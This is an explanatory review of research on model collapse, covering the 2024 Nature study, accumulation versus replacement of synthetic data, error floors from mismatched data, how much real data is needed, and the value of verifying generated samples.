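# Model collapse and the limits of synthetic training data as a substitute for human text and compute

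## What model collapse is and what the 2024 Nature study showed

Model collapse is the degradation that can occur when developers train each new generative model on the output of the previous one. A 2023 preprint named the idea, which became widely known in July 2024, when *Nature* published a revised version of the preprint. Most of the worry is about language models, because their training data comes largely from the web and they now write a growing share of the text there. Much of the later argument is about a remedy that *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) describes as simple, namely keeping some of the human data and adding the generated text to it.

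A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually came next in the training text. Developers do most of this in pretraining, a long run over an enormous body of text, and may follow it with fine-tuning, a shorter run on a smaller set. Test loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gives to the actual tokens in real text it has not seen. Perplexity is the exponential of test loss. A model with a perplexity of 34 is about as uncertain as someone guessing among 34 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

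A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size, data or compute. Compute is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation.

Developers want synthetic data, which is training text written by a model, because human text is finite and their use of it has grown fast. Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025, *Position*). Developers also hope that text written for training will produce a better model than raw web pages do with the same amount of compute.

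### Early collapse, late collapse and three kinds of error

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues define model collapse as a process that runs over generations of models. In each generation, someone fits a model to data and then samples it to make data for the next model. In early model collapse, the model loses information about the tails of the distribution, its rare and improbable parts. In late model collapse, it converges on a distribution that has little resemblance to the original, often with much less variance. Early collapse is easy to miss because rare material makes up a small part of any test set, so a model can get much worse at it while its average loss hardly changes. Other researchers use the term differently (Schaeffer and colleagues count eight definitions), but here it refers to early and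 late collapse.

Shumailov and colleagues trace model collapse to three sources of error. The main one is finite sampling, because any sample of limited size misses some of what the distribution contains. The second is limited expressiveness. A single bell curve fitted to data with two humps will have the wrong shape however much data there is. The third is imperfect learning, where the training procedure or the choice of objective leads away from the best fit even though the model could represent it and the data would support it. *The Curse of Recursion*, the preprint (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2023), listed only two sources because it combined expressiveness and learning.

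Sampling error causes most of the collapse because it occurs in every generation, whereas limited expressiveness, on its own, causes error only in the first. For example, if the first model can represent only one peak, it merges two peaks in the original data into one, and the next model can copy that single peak perfectly.

### How sampling error adds up

The simplest case is a list of words with fixed probabilities and a "model" that copies the word frequencies in its data. This model has no errors of expressiveness or learning, so any error comes from sampling. If a word has probability 1/1,000 and the sample contains 1,000 words, the word appears once on average, but the chance that it never appears is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If it doesn't appear, the next model gives it a probability of zero, and no later model can sample it.

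A word that survives the first generation can still be lost in a later one. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) gives a formula for how the chance of survival falls over generations. By that formula, the word in this example has about a 16% chance of remaining after ten generations (own calculation). If the loop runs long enough, only one word remains, because any word can drop out until one is left, and none can come back. Each word's chance of being the last one equals its original probability.

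Collapse in this toy model can take a very long time. Suresh and colleagues find that the time it takes to lose a word grows roughly in proportion to the number of times it occurred in the original data. A word that occurred 100 times has at least a 63% chance of lasting 100 generations. For total collapse onto a single outcome, Schaeffer and colleagues give an expected time proportional to the sample size multiplied by the entropy of the original distribution, a measure of how spread out it is. Applying the toy model literally to a stock of text the size of the public internet's, they conclude that humanity could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse.

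That is reassuring about late collapse but much less so about early collapse. An item expected to appear once in the data has a 37% chance of disappearing in the first round, whether the data set holds a thousand words or a trillion. With a bigger data set, only rarer items face this risk, but some always do, and language has a great many rare items.

Unlike the toy example, a neural language model gives every token a probability above zero, as *Why language models collapse when trained on recursively generated text* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) assumes in its proof. A word can therefore always return in principle, although one whose probability has fallen to one in a billion is gone for most practical purposes. The argument that lost words can never return is only an approximation for real models.

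For continuous data, Shumailov and colleagues prove a theorem about repeatedly fitting Gaussians, or bell curves. They start with data from any distribution that has some spread, estimate the mean and variance from a fixed number of samples, M, and fit a Gaussian with those values. They then replace the old samples with M new ones drawn from that Gaussian, and repeat. Over the generations, the variance goes to zero with probability one, while the expected squared Wasserstein-2 distance between the fitted Gaussian and the original distribution grows without limit. For two one-dimensional Gaussians, this squared distance is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

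The theorem describes two separate failures. The variance shrinks to zero, which removes the tails, and the mean drifts, which makes the distance from the true distribution diverge. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the shrinking variance does not cause the divergence. The part of the distance that comes from the spread stays bounded, because as the standard deviation shrinks to zero, its difference from the true one tends to a constant. (They mistakenly mark this part as going to zero, but their argument requires only that it stay bounded.) The part that comes from the mean diverges. Each new estimate of the mean misses the previous one by a random amount, with an average squared error of σ²/M, where σ² is the original variance. Nothing corrects these errors, so they add up like the steps of a random walk, and after n generations the expected squared drift is σ²n/M. The supplement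 to *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* proves the divergence in the same way.

Suresh and colleagues show that in any single run the mean eventually stops wandering and settles at a finite value, because the steps shrink along with the variance. In the median run with large samples, it settles about 0.8 of an original standard deviation from the truth (own calculation). The expected value diverges because it averages over all possible runs, including increasingly rare ones in which the variance grew enormously. The theorem therefore does not imply that the mean diverges in a typical chain of models.

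In the recursion that Suresh and colleagues write down, each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor, a chi-squared variable with M−1 degrees of freedom divided by M−1, where M is the number of samples per generation. The factor averages exactly 1, but its logarithm averages about −1/(M−1), so the typical log-variance falls by about 1/(M−1) per generation. A 10% gain followed by a 10% loss leaves an investor 1% down for the same reason. With 100 samples, the typical variance takes about 69 generations to halve, and with a million samples it takes about 693,000 (own calculation). Suresh and colleagues also derive a formal bound in which the time to collapse grows in proportion to the sample size.

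The drift of the mean also depends on each generation's sample size. The expected squared drift is σ² × (1/M₀ + 1/M₁ + 1/M₂ + …), where Mᵢ is the sample size at generation i. This sum stays finite only if the sample size grows faster than linearly across generations. Shumailov and colleagues therefore suggested in the preprint that the amount of data would need to keep growing, perhaps quadratically, for the models to stay close to the true distribution. This analysis applies when each generation discards all earlier data.

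The supplement adds two demonstrations with small models trained from scratch. A fitted mixture of two Gaussians was visibly wrong by generation 50 and had shrunk almost to a point by generation 2,000. An autoencoder, a type of neural network, was trained to generate handwritten digits, and at generation 20 its images looked like a blend of all the digits.

### The language-model experiment

To test language models, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small 125-million-parameter model from Meta, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning lowered the model's perplexity on the wikitext2 test set from 115 to 34, so it had learned the task.

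The researchers then cut the training text into blocks of 64 tokens, fed each block to the fine-tuned model, and had it generate the next 64 tokens. They used five-way beam search, which keeps five candidate continuations going and returns the most probable. The resulting artificial data set was the same size as the original. They fine-tuned the pretrained model on it, used the result to generate another data set, and repeated the process up to generation 9. They ran the experiment five times with different random seeds.

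In one version they trained for five epochs (passes through the data) per generation and kept none of the original text. The authors reported that performance worsened by 20 to 28 points of perplexity, which would take the model from 34 to between 54 and 62. Schaeffer and colleagues read the published curves as showing that perplexity rises at first, then falls and levels off between 12.5% and 50% above the first model's, or at roughly 38 to 51. The two accounts may differ because one describes the peak and the other the plateau. On either reading, the later models still predicted Wikipedia text far better than OPT-125m had before any fine-tuning. When the preprint came out, the authors wrote on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper that "within a few generations, text becomes garbage". That is too strong a description of these perplexity scores, and in the paper itself they say that the models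 can still learn some of the task.

The other version mixed in a random 10% of the original data at every generation, and perplexity rose only slightly. In the published plot it peaks near 42, compared with 60 for the version without original data. This is probably the most useful result in the paper for anyone with an archive of human text. However, these models also trained for ten epochs instead of five, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the extra training from the effect of the retained data.

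The sample outputs are more striking than the scores. Given one prompt about medieval masons and the design of English church towers, the first model wrote a passable but unreliable paragraph about Perpendicular Revival churches. The generation 9 model described architecture as "home to some of the world's largest populations of" black-tailed, white-tailed, blue-tailed, red-tailed and yellow-tailed jackrabbits.

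Language models of the time were already prone to this kind of repetition, so the authors tested whether it alone explained the decline by repeating the experiment with a penalty of 2.0 on repeated sequences. The penalty pushed the models towards less probable continuations, and the models trained on those did even worse, with perplexity about double the original. This rules out repetition as the only cause. It does not show that the decline would still occur with a sensible way of generating text, because a heavy penalty distorts the output in a different direction.

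Shumailov and colleagues also used the first model to score the text that each later generation produced. Over the generations, a growing share of the text was highly probable under the first model, which fits with shrinking tails. But the later models also produced a new long tail of sequences that the first model would almost never have written, so they were accumulating errors of their own as well as losing variety.

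It is unclear how much of this comes from training on generated text as such and how much from beam search. The theory above assumes that each generation draws random samples from the model. Beam search instead searches for the most probable text, so it cuts off the tails by design, before sampling error can. It was well known to make open-ended writing generic and repetitive. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) documents this even with GPT-2 Large, a leading model at the time.

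In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) ran a similar loop on wikitext2 with different ways of choosing tokens. They used two other small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, and kept no generated text from earlier rounds.

| Model and method | Perplexity at generation 0 | Perplexity at generation 9 |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, beam search | 13.36 | 88.90 |
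| SmolLM2, plain sampling | 13.36 | 14.76 |
| GPT-2, beam search | 29.25 | 78.06 |
| GPT-2, plain sampling | 29.29 | 58.64 |

With SmolLM2, the collapse almost disappears when the model samples from its own probabilities. With GPT-2, it shrinks but remains serious. Drayson and colleagues left beam search out of their later experiments because they considered the collapse it produces unrealistic. Beam search seems to account for a good part of the damage in the *Nature* experiment, though the GPT-2 result suggests it may not account for all of it.

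The experiment also used a very small model, OPT-125m, and fine-tuned it, whereas the public worry is about pretraining large models. Each generation started from a pretrained model that had already learned from human text, and the prompts came from real Wikipedia articles. Both features should soften the decline. Shumailov and colleagues note in their preprint that only early signs of collapse appear when models are fine-tuned instead of trained from scratch. However, the version without original data discarded all earlier text after each round, which developers are unlikely to do, and this should make the decline worse than it would be in practice. One small experiment can't show how these effects would balance out at scale.

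Shumailov and colleagues write that they could easily repeat the work with larger models trained from scratch, but chose not to because of the carbon emissions. Their claim about pretraining therefore still rests on the theory and the toy models. Wang and colleagues report a harsher outcome for language models. They trained each generation only on text from the one before, and performance fell until the models did no better than one with random parameters. But their set-up also discards old data, so the result is evidence of how severe collapse can get under those conditions, not of whether developers will face them.

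The Nature study's conclusions are mostly about access to data. It argues that training on another model's samples can shift the distribution, so developers need to preserve the original human data and keep getting new data that language models did not write. It stresses the tails of the distribution because rare events often matter to marginalised groups and to the understanding of complex systems. It also predicts a "first mover advantage" for whoever collected web text before model-generated text became common online. Preserving access to human data requires knowing where a text came from, and the study says it is unclear how anyone could track generated content at scale. As one option, it suggests that the companies that build and deploy these models share the information needed to trace a text's origin. Without some such coordination, it warns, training new models may become harder for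 anyone who lacks either an old crawl of the web or direct access to large amounts of human writing.

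## Replacing old data and accumulating it

In the *Nature* experiment, later models trained without any of the original text did much worse than those whose training data included a tenth of it. A developer could go further and keep all the data, real and synthetic. Researchers therefore distinguish replacement, where each generation trains only on the newest synthetic data, from accumulation, where each generation trains on the real data plus all the synthetic data made so far. Under accumulation, the amount of real data stays the same, but if every generation adds as much data as there was at the start, the real share falls to a half for the second model, a third for the third, and eventually towards zero.

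### Small language models trained from scratch

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared the two regimes by pretraining language models from scratch, which Shumailov and colleagues had not done. They used a GPT-2 model with 9 million parameters and Llama 2 models with 12, 42 and 126 million. The training text was TinyStories, 470 million tokens of stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote at a kindergarten reading level. The data was therefore "real" only in the sense that it came from the distribution the models had to learn. That distribution is narrow, probably with much thinner tails than ordinary human text.

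After training a model for one epoch, the researchers sampled a new data set from it, as large as TinyStories. They either replaced the old data with this set or combined the two, and then trained a new model from random parameters.

| Model | Test loss, first model | Fourth model, accumulation | Fourth model, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9M | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| Llama 2, 12M | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 |
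| Llama 2, 42M | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 |
| Llama 2, 126M | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

Under replacement, the smallest model's loss reached 2.91 by the tenth generation, raising its perplexity from about 6 to 18 (own calculation). Sampling temperature had a large effect here too. At 0.3, which strongly favours the most probable tokens, the loss rose to 5.82 by the fourth generation and 9.85 by the tenth. Under accumulation, the same change in temperature made almost no difference to the loss (1.75 instead of 1.74).

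By the fourth generation, the accumulated data set is four times as large as the original, so size alone might explain the better result. To check, Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran a control in which each generation trained only on synthetic data from the latest model, but on as much data as the accumulating models had. The 9M model's loss still rose, to 2.18, so the extra data slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Because the control discards both the real data and the earlier synthetic data, it can't show how much of the benefit comes from keeping each.

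The loss probably falls under accumulation mostly because the models were undertrained, and one pass over a larger data set gives them more training steps. In one side experiment, which used only a fifth of TinyStories, the first model's loss was 2.56, and accumulation brought it down to 2.28 by the fourth generation. Training for three epochs on the same fifth, with no synthetic data, took fewer steps and gave a loss of 1.99.

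The researchers also tested two other kinds of generative model. GeoDiff, a diffusion model that generates the three-dimensional shapes of molecules, got much worse in its first synthetic generation under replacement, but its loss stayed roughly level under accumulation. The researchers also trained variational autoencoders, which compress images and generate new ones, on photographs of celebrities' faces. Under replacement, these ended up generating essentially a single face. Under accumulation, the error still rose, though much more slowly, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses and accessories. The model could still reconstruct glasses from a photograph that had them, but it had stopped generating them on its own. This closely resembles the early collapse that Shumailov and colleagues describe, even though accumulation is supposed to prevent it.

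### Why the error stays bounded

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with linear regression, extending Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe's analysis of replacement. The real data consist of T inputs with d features each. Every input x has a label y = w\*·x + noise, where w\* is the true set of weights and the noise has variance σ². The first model estimates the weights from these data, then produces synthetic data by labelling the same inputs with its estimate and adding fresh noise of the same variance. Test error here means the expected squared error on new real data minus σ², the part due to noise that no model could predict.

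Write ŵₙ for the estimate at generation n, and eₙ for the error that the noise in batch n causes when a model fits that batch alone. For independent, standardised Gaussian features, the expected squared size of eₙ is

c = σ²d/(T − d − 1).

When new data replaces the old data in each generation, each model copies the previous one and adds a new error, so ŵₙ = ŵₙ₋₁ + eₙ. The errors are independent, and the test error after n generations is c·n, where c is a constant.

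Under accumulation, every batch uses the same inputs, so fitting the pooled data gives the average of the separate fits. The first n − 1 batches average to ŵₙ₋₁, because that is how the previous model got its weights. The new batch alone would give ŵₙ₋₁ + eₙ. Therefore

ŵₙ = [(n − 1)ŵₙ₋₁ + ŵₙ₋₁ + eₙ]/n = ŵₙ₋₁ + eₙ/n.

When data accumulate, the new error from the nth generation is divided by n, so its square is divided by n². If each new squared error would be c before this division, the total after n generations is c·(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which never exceeds cπ²/6, or about 1.645c.

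The growing, all-synthetic data set falls between the two. At generation n it has nT samples from the latest model, so that generation adds an expected squared error of c/n. The total is c·(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n), which grows like the logarithm of n, without limit.

With σ² = 1, d = 10 and T = 111, c is 0.1, and the formulas give these test errors (own calculation):

| Generation | Replacement | Growing, all synthetic | Accumulation |
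|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.164 |

The theorem bounds the error under accumulation, but in this setting the synthetic data never help. The first model, trained on 111 real examples, has an error of 0.1, and every later model is worse. The tenth, trained on 1,110 accumulated examples, has an error of 0.155, whereas 1,110 real examples would have given about 0.009. A developer in this position would get the lowest error by stopping after the first model. The language models could improve because they had not finished learning from their data, but least squares finds the best fit at once and gains nothing from more training steps.

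Another reason not to rely too heavily on the regression result is that, in this line of work, the earlier models only label the data, as Barzilai and Shamir (2025) point out in *When Models Don't Collapse*. The inputs stay real, so rare inputs can't disappear.

### How far the result generalises

Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse or Thrive*, apply accumulation to the Gaussian loop from the *Nature* study, where the variance shrank to zero and the expected squared drift of the mean grew without limit. Here the model generates all the data, not only labels. With n samples per generation and σ² now the original variance, they prove that the expected variance settles at σ² × sin(π/√n)/(π/√n) and the expected squared error of the mean settles at σ² minus that amount. With 100 samples, the variance settles at 98.4% of σ² and the squared error of the mean at about 0.016σ² (own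 calculation). Real data alone would give an error of 0.01σ², so the error is again about 1.64 times as large.

Kazdan and colleagues also fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on about 12,500 examples of instruction-following. Test loss rose under replacement but stayed stable under accumulation. The exception to this stability was kernel density estimation, which draws a smooth curve by placing a small bump on every data point. In its simplest form, test loss may diverge even under accumulation, though very slowly. They say that choosing the width of the bumps carefully avoids this.

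Barzilai and Shamir prove a more general result for maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the parameters that give the training data the highest probability. Pretraining does approximately the same. Their theorem assumes that the log-probabilities change smoothly with the parameters, and that every change of parameters has a detectable effect on the distribution. It also assumes that the sample size per generation, n, grows at least as fast as a fixed power of the logarithm of the number of generations. Under these conditions, if data accumulates, the last model's distance from the truth is with high probability at most of order 1/√n, however many generations came before it. The proof relies on much the same sum of 1/i².

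The same paper shows that accumulation can fail almost immediately without these conditions. In one construction, the true distribution is uniform between 0 and 1. The family of models also allows a faint component between 2 and 3, where there are no real data, and a spike within it that becomes extremely narrow as its weight grows. The first model is almost exactly right, but it gives the empty interval a probability of order 1/n. When it generates n samples, there is a fixed chance, however large n is, that at least one lands there. The second model can then raise its likelihood by putting a tall spike on that point, which takes it far from the true distribution even though all the original data are still in the training set.

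For that example the researchers had to tailor the family of distributions to the sample size. In a second example, a single family fails at every sample size, after a number of generations that may grow as slowly as log log n. Barzilai and Shamir call both constructions artificial, and they doubt such a failure could occur without the abrupt changes these models allow. They also think neural networks mostly satisfy their assumptions, at least approximately, but I am less sure about that.

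Large networks usually have many directions in which the parameters can change with almost no effect on the output, and the theorem applies only to models without such directions.

### Eight meanings of collapse

Whether accumulating data avoids collapse also depends on how collapse is defined. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions, which they sorted into three families.

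| Family | What counts as collapse |
|---|---|
| Test loss on real data | A catastrophic rise; any rise above the loss from real data alone; a rise without limit over the generations |
| Shape of the distribution | The variance shrinks towards zero; separate peaks vanish or merge; the tails vanish; the model produces things that the real distribution doesn't contain |
| Value of more data | The scaling law changes, so that loss no longer falls with more data as it does for real data |

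The *Nature* study's early collapse, in which the tails of the distribution vanish, and its late collapse, in which the peaks merge, both belong to the second family of definitions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the first family, and in their theory, only an unlimited rise in test error counts as collapse. The regression models avoid collapse by that standard, but under the stricter definition, which counts any rise, they collapse from the second generation on.

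Two groups of researchers drew different conclusions from the same image experiment. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained StyleGAN2, an image generator, on 70,000 photographs of faces. They kept all the photographs in every generation's training data and added a growing pool of generated faces. They measured the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the features of generated and real images and is lower for better models. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the distance doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues concluded that a fixed set of real data "only delays the inevitable degradation". Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the plateau in the same figure that accumulating data avoids collapse.

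Both descriptions fit the curve, but neither shows whether the later models are good enough to use. A plateau at twice the original distance is a real loss of quality, and a few generations are weak evidence that the plateau will last. A later paper, *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024), accepts that accumulation can reduce the degradation, but says that earlier research had found no way to prevent it completely in a closed loop with no new outside information. It proposes a training method to prevent it.

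Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic or unlimited rise in test loss under realistic conditions. They do expect models to lose some of the tails of the real data distribution, but they can't say how much or how fast. The 2026 version of their paper has a new title, *Multiple Definitions & Unrealistic Assumptions of Model Collapse Distract from Real World Threats*, which puts more emphasis on the harms they consider likely.

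### Do data accumulate in practice?

Accumulation is arguably the more realistic regime, because training a model doesn't erase the text already on the internet, and developers can keep their old copies of it. Common Crawl, a non-profit, has an archive of web pages that goes back to 2008. People also keep writing new text, which most of these experiments leave out. When Alemohammad and colleagues added fresh real data in every generation, quality settled at a level that didn't depend on the first model, although too much synthetic data still made it worse.

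The best recent measurement of the mix comes from the Pew Research Center. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detector over 10,000 English-language pages that Common Crawl collected in July 2026 and found significant signs of AI writing or editing on 10%. The share was 35% among pages published after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In samples from 2026, it was around 10% for .com addresses and around 1% for .edu and .gov.

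The 10% figure is the more reliable of the two. Only about 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date that the researchers could read, and Pew Research Center warns that these are not a random subset of the web. The detector also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, most of them presumably by mistake. The study counts pages, not tokens, so it doesn't directly measure the synthetic share of a training set.

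Synthetic text still makes up a much smaller share of the web as a whole than of the training data in the experiments, where half of the second model's data was already synthetic. But it is most common on recent pages, and developers depend on those pages for information about recent events. An archive from 2021 preserves older human writing but contains nothing about what happened later.

Accumulation also requires a training budget that grows with the data, which developers may not have. Kazdan and colleagues tested a fixed budget by letting real and synthetic data pile up as before, but training each model on a random sample of fixed size from the pool. If every generation adds the same amount, real data make up only about a tenth of the sample by the tenth generation. Across five settings, including small language models pretrained on TinyStories, final test loss was higher than with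 full accumulation but lower than with replacement, and it usually levelled off. These results are encouraging but experimental, and Schaeffer and colleagues note that nobody had proved a bound for this regime.

Kazdan and colleagues also asked when synthetic data improve a model. They fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on different mixtures of real and synthetic examples. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding about 1,024 synthetic ones lowered the test loss. With more real examples, adding synthetic data almost always raised it. In some cases, removing all the synthetic data lowered the loss more than doubling the real data did.

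## How much real data is needed and what checking adds

Accumulation can keep the error bounded, but the error can still remain higher than necessary however much data the developer adds. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) prove in *Strong Model Collapse* that this happens in regression even when only 1% of the training data is synthetic.

### A floor under the error

The analysis covers a single round of training on n examples, of which a share p is synthetic. Real labels follow one set of weights, w₁, and synthetic labels follow another, w₂, with noise of variance σ² added to both. The mismatch w₂ − w₁ is random with covariance matrix Δ, whose trace, tr Δ, is the expected squared size of the mismatch.

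The test error then splits into three parts. Bias comes from a penalty that keeps the weights small, variance comes from noise in a limited sample, and an extra term comes from the mismatch. With abundant data and a weak penalty, the bias and variance vanish, but the extra term settles at about p²·tr Δ.

More data at the same p can't remove this floor, because it only brings the least-squares fit closer to the average of the two sets of weights, (1 − p)w₁ + pw₂. That average differs from the true weights by p times the mismatch, so even with unlimited data the squared error is p² times the squared mismatch.

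For d standardised features and no penalty, their formula is

test error ≈ (σ² + p(1 − p)·tr Δ) · d/(n − d) + p²·tr Δ.

The table sets σ² and tr Δ to 1. Dohmatob and colleagues class this mismatch as very low-quality synthetic data. The last column gives the number of examples per feature at which the shrinking part of the error equals the floor (own calculation).

| Synthetic share | Floor | Examples per feature |
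|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 10,100 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 110 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 6 |
| 100% | 1 | 2 |

"Strong" therefore describes how persistent the effect is, not how large. At 1% synthetic data, the error floor is one ten-thousandth of its level at 100%, and a developer with a few hundred examples per feature would hardly notice it. At 50%, the floor makes up most of the error even with little data. Giving synthetic examples less weight lowers the floor, but any fixed positive weight leaves one. With plenty of real data, the best weight is close to zero.

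The result depends on the mismatch Δ staying fixed as n grows. Barzilai and Shamir point out that this is a key difference from a loop in which data accumulate. In such a loop, a larger sample in each round also makes the generator more accurate, which shrinks the mismatch, so the two results don't contradict each other. A developer who generates a trillion tokens with one finished model is closer to the fixed case, while one who keeps retraining the generator on more real data is closer to the shrinking case. The theorem also counts as synthetic any training data from a distribution other than the one used for testing, so human text from the wrong source would produce the same floor.

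Dohmatob and colleagues also find that, in simplified neural networks, larger models are harmed more once the mismatch is substantial, because they fit the wrong labels more closely too. When the model has more parameters than training examples, making it larger can reduce the harm but doesn't eliminate it.

Their language-model tests are less conclusive. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on BabiStories, simple stories written by the open model Mixtral, and had the GPT-2 write new stories from the same prompts. They then trained models on mixtures of the two sets. With even moderate amounts of the new stories, loss fell more slowly as the training data grew. They expected loss to eventually plateau or fall much more slowly, but the experiment didn't show a plateau. In a separate test with only synthetic stories, larger models had lower loss than smaller ones below about 10 billion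 tokens and higher loss above about 30 billion. This agrees with the theory on model size, but the test didn't include a training set that is only 1% synthetic.

### Synthetic data first, real data afterwards

The floor also depends on the order of training. Li and Zou (2026), in *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, keep the two conflicting sets of labels but train by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights a little after each example, much as neural networks do. When real and synthetic examples arrive in random order, they find the same floor, proportional to p². When the model trains on all the synthetic examples first and all the real ones afterwards, the floor disappears at the same p, because every update in the second stage pulls the weights towards their true values and the effect of the starting weights gradually fades.

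This works only if the real data keeps growing too. If the synthetic share stays at 90%, a tenfold increase in the total requires ten times as much real data, and a model trained on the real data alone would also approach zero error. Avoiding the error floor is therefore not in itself a reason to use synthetic data.

Li and Zou give an exact condition for when a synthetic stage helps. It must leave the model with a better starting point than it would otherwise have, counting only the errors that would survive the same training on real data. The synthetic stage doesn't reduce the noise that comes from having few real examples. For a developer with a limited archive, the gain would have to come from things a model learns poorly from that archive, and a generator trained on the same archive is probably unreliable about those too.

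### How small a share is enough?

One answer is that a single data point is enough. In *Lost in Retraining*, Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) study exponential families, a class of fairly simple distributions that includes the coin toss and the Ising model of a magnet. In each round they draw M samples from the current model, add m samples from outside, and fit the next model to only these M + m samples. *Physical Review Letters* published a later version in 2026.

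With no outside data, the averages that determine the fit wander at random until they reach a boundary they can't leave. In the simplest Ising model, every spin ends up pointing the same way. One outside sample per round can prevent this, even as M goes to infinity. A larger M dilutes the outside sample, but it also slows the wandering by the same factor, so the balance stays the same.

The King's College London press release *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) reports that one data point prevents collapse "in all cases", but in the preprint the outcome depends on the model and on where the outside data come from. The preprint's standard for success is also weak, since the models only have to avoid getting stuck at the boundary.

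A coin example shows how weak this is. If the true probability of heads is q and each round includes m real tosses, the long-run formula from Jangjoo and colleagues gives a beta distribution with parameters 2mq and 2m(1 − q) for the model's learned probability of heads. For a fair coin and one real toss per round, that distribution is uniform. The loop never collapses, but after many rounds the model's estimate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Keeping the typical error to five percentage points takes about 50 real tosses per round, however many synthetic ones there are. If heads has a true probability of 1 in 1,000, one real toss per round and large enough synthetic samples leave the model's estimate below one in a million about 97% of the time, which effectively means the model has lost the tail (own calculations).

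At the other extreme, Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) write in *Preventing Model Collapse* that small, fixed proportions of real data appear to be insufficient. In their loop, data accumulate, and each round adds human and synthetic samples in a fixed ratio. They measure error with the Fisher-Rao distance, which, unlike ordinary distance, doesn't shrink towards zero just because there are many possible outcomes. They prove that the model ends up near a stable point if the ratio of human to synthetic data is above a certain threshold.

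If the rarest outcome has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the models sample from their unaltered probabilities, that threshold exceeds two million human samples for every synthetic one (own calculation). The theorem shows that such a ratio is sufficient, but it does not show that a smaller one fails. With unaltered sampling and no training error, the equation they analyse pulls the model towards the human distribution at any positive ratio. Their remark about small shares rests instead on a 2023 experiment by Briesch and colleagues.

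The same equation shows how a small share of human data can fail when models don't sample faithfully. Suppose an outcome has a true probability of 10%, and the models sample at temperature 0.5, which favours likely outcomes. If human data make up a tenth of each round's new data, the outcome's probability settles at about 1%. If they make up half, it settles at about 5% (own calculation).

Most of the disagreement therefore comes from what each analysis assumes about the generator's errors. Jangjoo and colleagues assume faithful sampling, so the errors are random, with no preferred direction, and a weak but steady influence from real data can limit them. Sharpened sampling biases every round in the same direction, as does the fixed mismatch in *Strong Model Collapse*. Real data then have to outweigh that bias, and their share matters a great deal, so no single minimum percentage covers both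 cases.

### The information argument

There is a more general argument that synthetic data can't help at all, whatever the proportions. It goes as follows:

1. A generator learned what it knows about the world from its training data.
2. Its samples depend only on the generator and on random numbers that have nothing to do with the world.
3. Processing data can't add information about the data's source. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality.
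4. The samples therefore carry no more information about the world than the training data did.
5. Training on the original data has already drawn out everything useful in it.
6. So training on the samples can't improve a model.

The argument is valid, and a closed loop comes close to meeting its premises. But developers can break it in two places.

Developers can add information from outside the generator, so that the samples no longer depend only on it. This information can come from a person who rejects false statements, a test suite that runs generated programs, or a document that the generator rewrites, if the generator hasn't already learned the document's contents. A yes-or-no check supplies at most one bit per sample, but a developer can check millions of samples.

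Real models also don't extract everything useful from their training data. A matrix determines its eigenvalues, the numbers that describe how it stretches space, so a list of eigenvalues adds nothing to the matrices for someone with unlimited computing power. A model with limited computing power can still learn a lot from the list, because someone else has done the calculation. Proofs and solutions to puzzles are similar, since they follow from what is already known but take work to find. Extra computation can't reveal facts that don't follow from the training data, such as who won an election held after the data ends.

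### What verification adds

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, tested whether a model's own probabilities identify the best answers it generates. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the eigenvalues of five-by-five matrices, using 200,000 examples. When it gave a single answer by always taking the most probable token, it came within 1% of the truth on 20.2% of test matrices. Counting the best of 50 candidate answers raised this to 60.4%, but selecting among the 50 by the model's own probabilities gave only 19.2%. The extra computation produced correct answers for many more matrices, but the model's probabilities didn't reliably identify them.

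They then trained new transformers on the generator's answers to fresh matrices. Without checking, even a model trained on 10 million examples, 50 times the original training set, was worse than the generator. When a perfect checker removed every answer off by more than 1%, accuracy nearly doubled.

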